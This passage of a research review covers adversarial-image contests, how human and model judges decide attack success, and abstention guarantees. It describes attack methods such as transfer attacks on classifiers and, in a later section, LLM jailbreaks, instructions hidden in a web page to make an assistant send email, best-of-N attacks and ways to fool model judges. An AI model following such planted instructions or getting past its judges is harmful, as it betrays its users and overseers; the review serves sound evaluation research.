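Attackers had no access to the target models but got some feedback. According to the contest's web page, Tianchi's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, a team could submit five times a day and the leaderboard was updated hourly. First prize was $20,000. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. The winners put the number of teams at 1,559, which may include teams that registered but never submitted.

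### The machine score

In the first two stages, an entry's score was

100 × success × naturalness × closeness.

Success is the share of altered photographs that the target model got wrong. Naturalness comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a network's internal features to compare the whole set of altered images with the whole set of originals. Closeness comes from another network-based measure, LPIPS, which compares each altered image with its own original:

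- naturalness = √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200)
- closeness = √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

Here L is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 counted as 0.2 and values above 0.7 counted as 0.7. An entry with 80% success, an FID of 38 and an LPIPS distance of 0.295 gets 0.9 for both naturalness and closeness, so its score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8.

If L is 0.7 or more, closeness is zero and so is the whole score. Chen and colleagues say they added this factor mainly to stop teams from submitting public images that models already got wrong. The bird-or-bicycle rules would have allowed such entries, but Chen and colleagues considered them meaningless in a contest about altering photographs.

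### The human score

In the final, annotators looked at each altered image next to its original. Five people judged whether the meaning had changed, and the majority decided. Five people also rated the quality of the image on a scale with five levels. The final score was

Σ over images with F(x̂) ≠ y of S_s(x̂) × S_q(x̂)/5.

F(x̂) is the model's answer to the altered image x̂, and y is the original label. S_s is 1 if the majority found the meaning unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality rating.

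Suppose a team alters a photograph of a lighthouse and the model answers "castle". Four of the five annotators say the picture still means the same, so S_s = 1. The quality ratings are 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, which average 4, so the image adds 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 to the team's score. The image would have added nothing if three annotators had found the meaning changed, or if the model had still answered "lighthouse". The highest possible total is 5,000.

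In this example 5 is the best rating, but Chen and colleagues list the levels in the opposite order, from level 1 for an image that looks basically the same as the original to level 5 for one in which people can barely identify the object. On that scale, the formula would give an image that looks unchanged 0.2 and a barely recognisable one 1. In the winning team's account, high ratings are good, so either the annotators used the reverse scale or the organisers converted the ratings before adding them up.

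### The top five

| Place | Team | Success, stage 1 | Success, stage 2 | Machine score, stage 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | 86.96% | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | 46.08% | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 76.6% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| 4 | Advers | 95.14% | 80.0% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 80.0% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv came second despite having the lowest success rate of the five in both earlier stages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the good visual quality of its images, but the teams' own figures suggest a different reason. AdvRandom calculated the average quality of each team's successful images on a scale with a maximum of 5, counting an image as 0 if its meaning had changed. It reported 2.85 for itself and 2.3 for the runner-up. At those averages, AdvRandom needed to fool the model on about 78%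 of the photographs to score its 2,210 points, and GoodAdv on about 92% to score its 2,114. (The 2.3 may belong to fangzheng00, whose reported success rate of 78.38% gives the same quality. In that case, GoodAdv's quality was at most 2.3 and its success rate at least 92%.) GoodAdv therefore seems to have done well in the final because its attack had become much more successful, while AdvRandom won on quality.

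Image quality strongly affected the score. Advers fooled the model on 95.48% of photographs in the final, but its average quality works out to only 1.9, and it finished almost 400 points behind AdvRandom.

### Why a norm-based attack won

In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, AdvRandom's members (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) split the total score into the success rate and the average reward per successful image, and assumed that the reward falls as the image moves away from the original. The best strategy is then to find the smallest change that fools the model. They measured the change by the largest difference at any pixel, which is also the measure used on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

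The attackers couldn't see the target model, so they used two groups of eight networks as stand-ins, one to attack and one to check the results.

1. Set the limit to 4 on the 255 scale and attack the first group, using the momentum method from 2017. At each step, randomly resize and pad the image and smooth the gradient, so that the attack doesn't depend on details of the first group.
2. Show the altered image to the second group.
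3. If the second group gives the true label a probability below 1%, stop and submit the image.
4. Otherwise, raise the limit to the next value in the list 6, 8, 12, 16, 32, 64, and try again.

The harder a photograph is to attack, the more the attack changes it, whereas a fixed limit would allow the same amount of change to every photograph.

Three other teams in the top five also made small changes to pixels. Advers used a limit of 32 and fangzheng00 a limit of 16. DemiguiseWoo penalised perceptual distance, but its 50 steps could move a pixel by no more than 17 in total. The exception, GoodAdv, split each photograph into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and changed the fine ones most, because people are less sensitive to them.

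Advers considered alternatives, including generating images with a neural network and sticking a conspicuous patch on the photograph. The team says it tried many methods in the first stage and chose small pixel changes because they got "a higher machine score". This is direct evidence that the scoring led at least one team to return to norm-bounded attacks.

The human score had the same effect. An image got full marks only if it looked basically the same as the original. An image with a visible change but a clearly identifiable object scored one level lower and lost a fifth of its points. The scoring therefore penalised every visible change, even though the organisers had asked for large and visible changes.

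The choice of target models probably also mattered. The organisers protected these accurate networks only by padding and blurring the input, so small changes were enough to fool them. Liu and colleagues also developed a colour and texture attack, which they didn't enter, and compared it with their pixel attack on a range of networks. One adversarially trained network labelled 80.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 78.7% under the pixel attack and 47.8% under the colour and texture attack. On EfficientNet-L2, an ordinary network of the same design as one of the second-stage targets, the pixel attack was slightly more effective. Accuracy was 81.3% under that attack and 86.0% under the colour and texture attack. If the organisers had used adversarially trained targets, more teams might have had a reason to try changes outside the norm ball. However, these accuracies use the original labels,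 so some of the apparent errors may be images whose meaning had changed.

### From final scores to confident mistakes

Each image could add at most 1 point, so AdvRandom's 2,210 points must have come from at least 2,210 photographs. For each of these, most annotators judged the meaning unchanged and the model gave a wrong label. Many were probably confident mistakes, although agreement among most annotators who could see the original image is a much weaker requirement than agreement among all annotators, each of them certain.

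We can learn little from this about how well a careful model could do, because the target models had no way to abstain and the contest had no defence track. The organisers chose the targets, and nobody had an incentive to build a model that recognised altered photographs and declined to label them. Defenders did compete in 2017 and 2018, but the rules counted abstaining as an error.

The final score is also a sum over 5,000 photographs, so it measures average success. An attacker who found the only clear picture a model got wrong would have earned at most 1 point out of 5,000.

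### Human judging since 2021

Later researchers have tended to use "unrestricted" in the 2021 sense. In *SCOOTER*, a method for testing such attacks on people, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered version of a given image that people don't perceive as altered. They had 346 participants rate images from six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, a type of image generator. People noticed the changes made by all six. The attacks therefore failed by the study's definition, but visible changes wouldn't matter to judges who only had to say whether a picture showed a bird. Fazlija and colleagues also warn that automated measures predict human perception poorly, which casts some doubt on the machine scores that decided half the places in the 2021 final.

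Searches found no adversarial image contest from 2025 or 2026 in which people judged the entries, but they may have missed one. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a contest in which a language model judged attacks that combined images and text. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which teams had to attack driving models while preserving the camera images. The leading team scored 56.81 in the first phase, and 0.68 points separated the top three.

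Organisers still use human judges in other image contests. In *NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (2025), ten teams per track qualified by machine score, and a user study of their results on 50 more images then counted towards the final ranking. But those teams were repairing damaged photographs, not trying to fool a classifier.

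## How human judges decide that an input is unambiguous

When attackers may submit any image, the result depends on the people who judge whether each image is unambiguous. If they wrongly accept an image, a good model fails the test, and if they wrongly reject one, a bad model passes. Their error rates depend on the questions they answer and on how the organisers combine the answers.

### The questions for the bird-or-bicycle judges

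Brown and colleagues wrote a fixed form for their judges that begins by asking whether the photo contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Toys, drawings and other depictions count as a "yes". Judges can answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or an unsure version of either. A judge who picks "definitely yes" also has to be confident "that no other tasker will guess 'no'", so someone who is personally sure but expects others to disagree should choose an unsure answer.

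If a judge rules out one class and sees at least a possible example of the other, more questions follow. The judge marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle, then says whether these statements are true:

- the object is complete, with no part of it outside the image;
- nothing else covers any part of it;
- it is a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one, and not a painting, sculpture or toy.

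An image is unambiguous only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, the object passes all three checks, and the object takes up at least half the image. These rules exclude many images that anybody would recognise at once.

| Picture | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| A gull in a clear sky | The bird takes up less than half of the image |
| A close-up of an eagle's head | Part of the bird is outside the image |
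| A woman riding a bicycle | Her leg hides part of the frame |
| A child's drawing of a duck | It is a depiction |
| A sparrow on a cycle-lane sign | The painted bicycle counts as a bicycle |

The size rule is also unclear for bicycles, which consist largely of gaps. In many close-ups, the bicycle will cover half of the image if judges count everything inside its outline, but hardly any bicycle will if they count only the frame, tyres and spokes.

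Strict rules make a successful attack hard to dispute, because nobody can blame the error on a bad picture. But they also limit what can be concluded about a model that withstands the attacks. Brown and colleagues were worried about self-driving cars, which must recognise a cyclist half hidden behind a parked van. Under their rules, a model could still win the prize even if it classified that cyclist's bicycle as a bird.

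### Voting rules and their two errors

A panel can make two kinds of mistake. In a false break, it accepts a label that a large panel with plenty of time would reject, so a model that answered correctly loses. In a missed break, it rejects a clear picture that the model got wrong.

The bird-or-bicycle rules require unanimity among at least three judges. The 2020 digit study used a threshold of 70%, and the final of the 2021 ImageNet contest used a majority of five. If each of n judges independently picks a given wrong label with probability p, and the rule requires k votes, the chance that the panel accepts the wrong label is

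Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. For three judges, this is p³ under unanimity and 3p² − 2p³ under majority vote.

Suppose 100 teams each upload ten images a day for 90 days, 90,000 images in all, and the model under attack labels them all correctly. If each judge carelessly picks the wrong label 1% of the time, three judges will all pick it once in a million images. The expected number of false breaks is then 90,000 × 0.01³, or 0.09.

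If one image in 1,000 is misleading, so that each judge gets it wrong 30% of the time, the 90 such images add 90 × 0.3³, or about 2.4, false breaks. The table compares the rules under these assumptions. Its figures for missed breaks are based on each judge confirming a clear picture 95% of the time.

| Panel and rule | Expected false breaks from carelessness | Expected false breaks from misleading images | Real breaks accepted |
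|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, unanimity or 70% | 0.09 | 2.4 | 86% |
| Three judges, majority | 27 | 19 | 99% |
| Five judges, unanimity | under 0.0001 | 0.2 | 77% |
| Five judges, 70% (four votes) | 0.004 | 2.8 | 98% |
| Five judges, majority | 0.9 | 15 | 99.9% |

With three judges, a 70% threshold is the same as unanimity, because two out of three is only 67%.

Unanimity suits a contest because wrongly rejecting an image does less harm than wrongly accepting one. An attacker whose image fails because one judge was careless can upload a similar one the next day. If each attempt has an 86% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of two passes is 98%. A false break eliminates a good model, and only an appeal can reverse it. In a study that estimates how many altered images have a new label, both errors distort the result and nobody gets a second try, so a threshold such as 70% agreement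 makes more sense.

Requiring unanimity also makes the meaning of "unambiguous" depend on how many judges there are. If 2% of people would hesitate over an image, it has a 94% chance of passing a panel of three but only a 55% chance of passing a panel of 30.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

In this example, the misleading images cause nearly all of the expected false breaks, about 2.5 in total, but raise the judges' average error rate only from 1% to 1.03%. Organisers who checked their judges on a random sample of images would not notice the difference. A perfect model that never abstained would have only an 8% chance of getting through the 90 days without a false break, so the design needs both the right to appeal and the review board.

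Attackers also choose their images, so the judges' average error rate, like a model's, doesn't reveal their worst case. An attacker who found a way to mislead each judge 30% of the time would need about 37 uploads, or four days, to expect one false break. The form offers some protection, since a misled judge must also be certain and expect every other judge to agree.

Voting removes errors best when judges err independently, and some evidence suggests they don't. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a test of language models made from altered sentences. They first checked their human judges on 100 ordinary examples for each of five tasks. When deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, individual judges were right 89.2% of the time on average, and their combined vote was right on 95% of examples. Five independent judges of that accuracy would have reached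 about 98.9% by majority vote, and even three would have reached 96.8%.

The other three tasks with two possible answers follow the same pattern. Across all four tasks, the vote was wrong on 32 of 400 examples. If the five judges had made their errors independently, it would have been wrong on about eight. Some of the official labels for those 32 may be mistaken, but in each case several judges gave the same answer, which differed from the label.

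### Images that mislead people in a hurry

Attackers can also produce shared errors on purpose, at least when people have very little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage.

They made the images by attacking ten networks at once, hoping the changes would also fool people. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the edges of the picture, as the human eye does. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 or 40 on the 0–255 scale, depending on the version of the image, compared with the usual limit of 8 for CIFAR-10.

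Each participant looked at a cross in the middle of a screen. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random black-and-white patterns to interrupt any further processing. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The images came in four versions:

- an unaltered photograph;
- the photograph with a change designed to make networks choose the other class;
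- the photograph with that change turned upside down, which adds the same amount of noise but no longer matches the picture;
- a photograph of something else entirely, such as an aeroplane, altered to look like one of the two classes to a network.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the unaltered ones. They also did worse on them than on the upside-down versions, although this difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. Poorer image quality alone therefore can't explain the errors. When neither answer was right, people chose the class that the attackers had intended more than half of the time in all three groups. The attack thus pushed different people towards the same wrong label, which an attacker would need to do to get past a unanimous panel.

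Contest judges have far more than 63 milliseconds, and they have to look closely to mark the pixels of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues say that their changes to images generally didn't mislead people who could take their time, but they offer little evidence for this. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and they emailed 13 participants after the experiment to ask about one spider image that people often mistook for a snake.

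They also show an altered cat that looks like a dog even after a long look. The image wasn't part of the experiment, and they had picked a photograph in which the cat already looked somewhat like a dog. Contest attackers could pick their starting pictures in the same way, but they would have trouble finding a bird that looks like a bicycle, which is a good reason to choose two such different classes.

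If an image misled everyone, even with unlimited time to look, it would be unclear what the error was. Elsayed and colleagues treated the original photograph's label as the truth, and noted that research on fooling people who aren't rushed would need a better standard than human labels. The contest avoids this problem by treating the panel's final verdict as the truth.

### Looking altered and having a certain label

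In SCOOTER, one of the most careful studies of human judges, Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. Participants rated each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The researchers put a lot of work into finding reliable participants. Each person had to

- read five colour-vision test images correctly, since many attacks change colours;
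- pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs;
- pass at least five of six attention checks during the main task, such as an image with a written instruction to choose a particular rating.

These checks removed 38 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment: 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, and five failed the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74. Everyone invited had said they weren't colour-blind. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some who failed the colour test weren't paying attention, because many missed the image with no digit in it. A contest with only three judges per image should probably test its judges at least as thoroughly.

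Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones. The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the two groups looked equally real. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2, and the researchers called an attack imperceptible only if the data ruled out such a difference in both directions. An ordinary significance test can't show that the groups looked equally real, because a small or noisy study may fail to find a difference that exists.

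None of the six attacks passed. The best one, AdvPP, uses an image generator to sharpen edges and distort backgrounds. Its images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. This gap of 1.1 points is more than five times the margin. The gaps for the other attacks were between 1.9 and 2.7 points.

An image can look altered and still have a clear label. One of the attacks, Natural Color Fool, turned a green lizard in a photograph an unrealistic red, but people can still see that it is a lizard. The label can also be uncertain when a picture looks completely real, as with a distant shape that might be a bird.

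Fazlija and colleagues require a reference image that the model labelled correctly, which excludes unaltered photographs and images generated from scratch, though the contest would accept both. They also require that the label people choose most often stays the same, which is a much weaker condition than certainty. With three possible labels, the most common one could be chosen by just over a third of the judges. The experiments didn't test this condition, because participants only rated how real the images looked.

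SCOOTER's statistics describe whole attacks, not single images. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had planned to recruit 690 people for each of the first three attacks. After collecting data on those attacks from 196 people, they concluded from simulations that 50 people would be enough to measure an attack's average rating. But an attacker needs only one image to break a model. The study's 17,300 ratings of altered images cover a collection of 6,924, or about 2.5 ratings per image, which is too few to establish whether any particular image is unambiguous.

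### Checking the labels of altered text

Altered text needs human checks even more than altered photographs, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some attacks introduced typos, some replaced words with supposed synonyms, and others rearranged the sentence.

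To qualify as a judge, a worker had to label at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, between 33 and 70 qualified. Five qualified workers labelled each altered example, and the researchers kept the example only if at least four of them chose its original label.

For the attacks that altered individual words, human judges rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw. The paper's summary says that around 90% of all altered examples were invalid or ambiguous, which overstates what the judges found because automatic filters had already removed most of the examples. For the word-level attacks, these filters removed between 77% and 85%, depending on the task. One filter discarded examples with too many changed words. Another discarded examples that didn't also fool two other models, which has nothing to do with whether people can understand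 them.

The judges' rule also did not require all five judges to agree. A judge picked at random matches the majority 80% of the time when four of the five agree, and 100% of the time when all five do. Wang and colleagues report average matches of 85% to 92% on the accepted examples, which implies that all five judges agreed on only about a quarter to three-fifths of them, depending on the task. The other examples would not count as unambiguous under the contest's rules.

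The researchers also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a score that is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 before the human check and from 0.44 to 0.67 afterwards. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had discarded the examples on which people disagreed.

One of the paper's sample attacks changes "influenced" to "infected" in the first of two questions, so that it asks which strangers have "infected" your life. The second question asks which strangers have had the greatest influence on your life. Under the official label, the two questions still mean the same thing. Most readers can guess what the writer meant, but a model that takes "infected" literally isn't obviously making a mistake.

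About 35% of the final test examples didn't go through the five-judge check. Wang and colleagues considered them valid either by design or because people had already checked them for earlier data sets. They include sentences with a random web address or the words "and true is true" added.

### When nobody can define success

Whether a picture contains a bird usually has a clear answer, but many current tests of language models don't. In these tests, researchers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Rando and colleagues argue that robustness to jailbreaks is harder to evaluate than the robustness of image classifiers, because "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, people without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since asking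 a model to repeat a harmful text often produces that text but reveals no interesting weakness.

Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model should not give instructions for explosives in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Somebody still has to decide which answers break the rule, even though the rule is simple to state.

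Rando and colleagues describe two difficulties that don't always occur together: attackers can submit anything, and nobody can say exactly what counts as success. The bird-or-bicycle contest has only the first. Attackers may submit any image, but the rules define success by a few people's answers to fixed questions. Some tests of language models also define success clearly. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make an AI assistant send an email, the tester can check whether it sent the email. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness concentrate on clearly defined problems, and admit that even those may remain unsolved.

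This seems right for research that aims to measure progress, but less precise tests can still be useful. Rando and colleagues themselves say that showing people can manipulate a deployed model is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly.

### Language models as judges

Because human judges are slow and expensive, many researchers now use a language model to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model under test. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

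*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five attack methods to send harmful requests to four language models, and people rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired raters' verdicts 95% of the time. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

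The sample makes the automatic judges look worse than they would in everyday use, because people rated only answers that a fifth automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But researchers report flagged answers as successful attacks, so errors among them affect published success rates.

Raters had to judge whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless recipe for a weapon could still count as harmful. This probably helped raters agree, but it means the labels measure the model's willingness to comply more than the danger of its answers.

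Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. One method in the study, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten in 10,000 attempts, so the attack will almost certainly appear to succeed even if the model never produces anything harmful. The same arithmetic applies to false breaks in a contest with 90,000 images. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and the precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 40%.

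Models have similar trouble with images. Fazlija and colleagues gave SCOOTER's rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, at a cost of at most about $4.90 per attack, compared with about $293 for human participants. GPT-4o gave a negative rating to between 89% and 95% of the altered images from four of the six attacks, but to only 61% for the fifth and 29% for AdvPP. It was least reliable on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against people for each new kind of attack.

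In a contest with prizes, an attacker could also exploit a model judge by searching for a picture of a bird that the judge misclassifies as a bicycle. The defending model's correct answer would then be counted as a mistake. Using a model only to screen images before people see them would be safer. If it wrongly rejected a clear picture, the attacker could upload another, and if it let through an ambiguous one, the human judges could still reject it.

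## Guarantees for models that may abstain

Even with perfect judges, a contest can show only that attackers haven't found a confident mistake yet. A proof could establish more, and several exist for models that may abstain. They all depend on assumptions about where the inputs come from or what the correct labelling rule looks like, and most only limit the number of mistakes.

### Risk and coverage curves

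Suppose model A labels ten clear pictures of birds and bicycles, and its owner sorts the answers by confidence. Each row of the table gives the coverage and selective risk if the owner sets the threshold so that the model answers only that picture and those above it. Plotting the two columns against each other gives the model's risk and coverage curve. Model B gives the same ten answers with the same confidence scores, except that its wrong answer on the seventh picture has a score of 0.995, which moves it to the top of the list.

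| Confidence (A) | Answer (A) | Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.97 | Right | 30% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.93 | Right | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Right | 60% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 0.84 | Wrong | 70% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.76 | Right | 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.65 | Wrong | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
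| 0.55 | Right | 100% | 20% | 20% |

At 80% coverage, both models get seven of eight answers right, an accuracy of 87.5%. But model A makes no errors up to 60% coverage, so a threshold just above 0.84 would remove all its errors. Any threshold that lets model B answer at least one picture also lets through its most confident error, so it can avoid errors only by always abstaining. Accuracy at a fixed coverage doesn't show this difference.

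The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an ideal score as one that ranks every wrong answer below every right one, even if its values can't be read as probabilities. On ImageNet, they compared the largest softmax output with a score based on how much the output varied when they ran the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate for the same network was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

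### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing never lowers the score. Model A would score 8 by answering for all ten pictures and 6 by abstaining on the last four. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is one reason language models confidently state falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

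They propose choosing a confidence target t and telling the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. One that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain. Model A would now score 8 − 18 = −10 for answering everything and 6 for stopping after the sixth picture. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for the latter, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

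Stating the target matters because a model can't choose the best threshold without being given the penalty. It also lets examiners test whether the model's behaviour matches its confidence. They can ask the same questions with different targets and check whether the model abstains more and makes fewer errors as the target rises.

This penalty gives models a better incentive than plain accuracy does, and a few question sets already count "not attempted" separately from "wrong". But any finite penalty still allows confident mistakes. With t = 0.9, for example, a model can make up for each one with nine right answers. The bird-or-bicycle contest effectively makes the penalty infinite.

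### Certifying an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target, such as 2%, with high probability. It needs a trained network and a set of labelled images held out from training.

1. Sort the images by the network's confidence.
2. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the answers above it and the errors among them.
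3. Calculate an upper limit b on the true error rate from these counts.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the network answers more images. Otherwise, raise it. Continue from the middle of the remaining range until only one position is left.

If k of n answers are wrong, b is the solution of

Σ from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors when the true error rate is b. If δ is 0.001, a true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than one time in a thousand. Each new threshold is another chance for the limit to be wrong, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries, which is 13 for 5,000 images.

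The researchers aimed for a confidence of 99.9% and measured the coverage on images they had set aside.

| Test images | Coverage with at most 2% errors | Coverage with at most 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet | 25.9% | 48.8% |

A low error rate is therefore affordable on an easy task but costs most of the coverage on a hard one.

The guarantees seem too strong, because the evidence doesn't support 99.9% confidence in the thresholds. For a target of 1% on CIFAR-10, the published figures imply 31 errors among 3,911 answers. With δ = 0.001 divided among 13 thresholds, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5% on the error rate, but the paper reports 0.99%. For the 2% target, the formula gives about 2.5%, and the paper reports 1.99%. The thresholds still worked well in practice, since the error rate on the images set aside for testing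 stayed below the target in every experiment.

The formula becomes much simpler if the model makes no errors. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A model that answers 1,000 random inputs without an error has a true error rate of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million random inputs without an error.

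Only answered inputs count, so testing a model with 80% coverage would require about 3.75 million images. With three judges per image, the answered ones alone would need nine million judgements. At that scale, the judges' own errors would also start to matter.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that the test inputs and all future inputs are independent random draws from the same source, but an attacker doesn't draw at random. If the model fails on one photograph in ten million, a test of three million photographs will probably miss the failure, but an attacker who finds one can submit it every time.

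In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on handwritten letters. They trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and abstain at the same time, on eight lower-case letters. On ordinary letters, it abstained 21% of the time and got 0.02% of its answers wrong. To imitate a spammer, they looked for one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256. The error rate rose to 76.78%, but the network abstained hardly more often.

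According to the paper, half of this test set was ordinary letters. In that case, fewer than half of the answers could have been wrong, so the 76.78% probably refers to the attacker's copies alone. The exact share matters little, because the attacker could have raised it by adding more copies.

SelectiveNet did much better on inputs that weren't chosen to fool it. On a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals, which it had never seen, it abstained 46% of the time and got 0.81% of its answers wrong. A model that can abstain can therefore handle unfamiliar inputs well and still be vulnerable to a deliberate search for its errors.

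### Answering only when all the rules agree

A model can avoid mistakes on every input, including those an attacker chooses, if its designers know enough about the correct labelling rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect learning in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known collection of candidate rules and that all training labels are correct. The model keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and answers only when those candidates all agree.

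Suppose the task is to sort numbers into "low" and "high", and the true rule is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 100. If the training examples show that 41 is low and 47 is high, the cut-off must lie between them. The model can safely answer "low" up to 41 and "high" from 47. It abstains in between, so an attacker who submits 44 gets no answer.

The proof is that the true rule fits the training examples, so it is always among the remaining candidates. If the candidates all agree on an input, they therefore agree with the true rule.

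No other method that never errs can have higher coverage. If two remaining candidates disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer might be wrong.

The guarantee against mistakes holds wherever the input comes from, but the guarantee on coverage applies only to inputs from the same source as the m training examples. For a finite collection of |F| rules, coverage is at least

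1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ, where O(…) hides a constant factor. Without the option to abstain, a learner that fits the training examples has an error rate of at most (ln |F| + ln(2/δ))/m. With a million candidate rules and δ = 0.05, about 1,750 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 1%. To guarantee no errors at all and 99% coverage, the learner may need something like 100 million examples, because the number of rules now counts in full and not through its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some collections this cost is unavoidable.

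For infinite collections of classifiers, the guaranteed coverage can fall to zero. This has been shown for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Suppose the training points lie on a circle and are all labelled "bird". A straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all the training points. A classifier that labels only the new point "bicycle" therefore still fits the training data, so the model has to abstain, however many training points it has seen.

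Coverage may be higher on real data. If the inputs form a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the training set grows. The method is also practical for linear classifiers. To decide about a new point, the computer adds it to the training set labeled as a bird and checks whether a line can still separate the classes, then does the same with the point labeled as a bicycle. It abstains only if both checks succeed.

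The guarantee of no mistakes no longer holds if the labels contain noise or no candidate rule is exactly right. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv give a strategy that matches the best candidate rule on the inputs it answers, but that rule may itself be wrong. The strategy also requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which is too hard to compute exactly, so they used an approximation in their experiments.

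Nobody can write down a collection of rules that is certain to contain the one people use to label photographs of birds. A very large collection, such as all the labellings that a big neural network could learn, is more likely to contain it. But that collection would probably also include rules that fit every training picture and still disagree about almost any new one, so the model would nearly always abstain.

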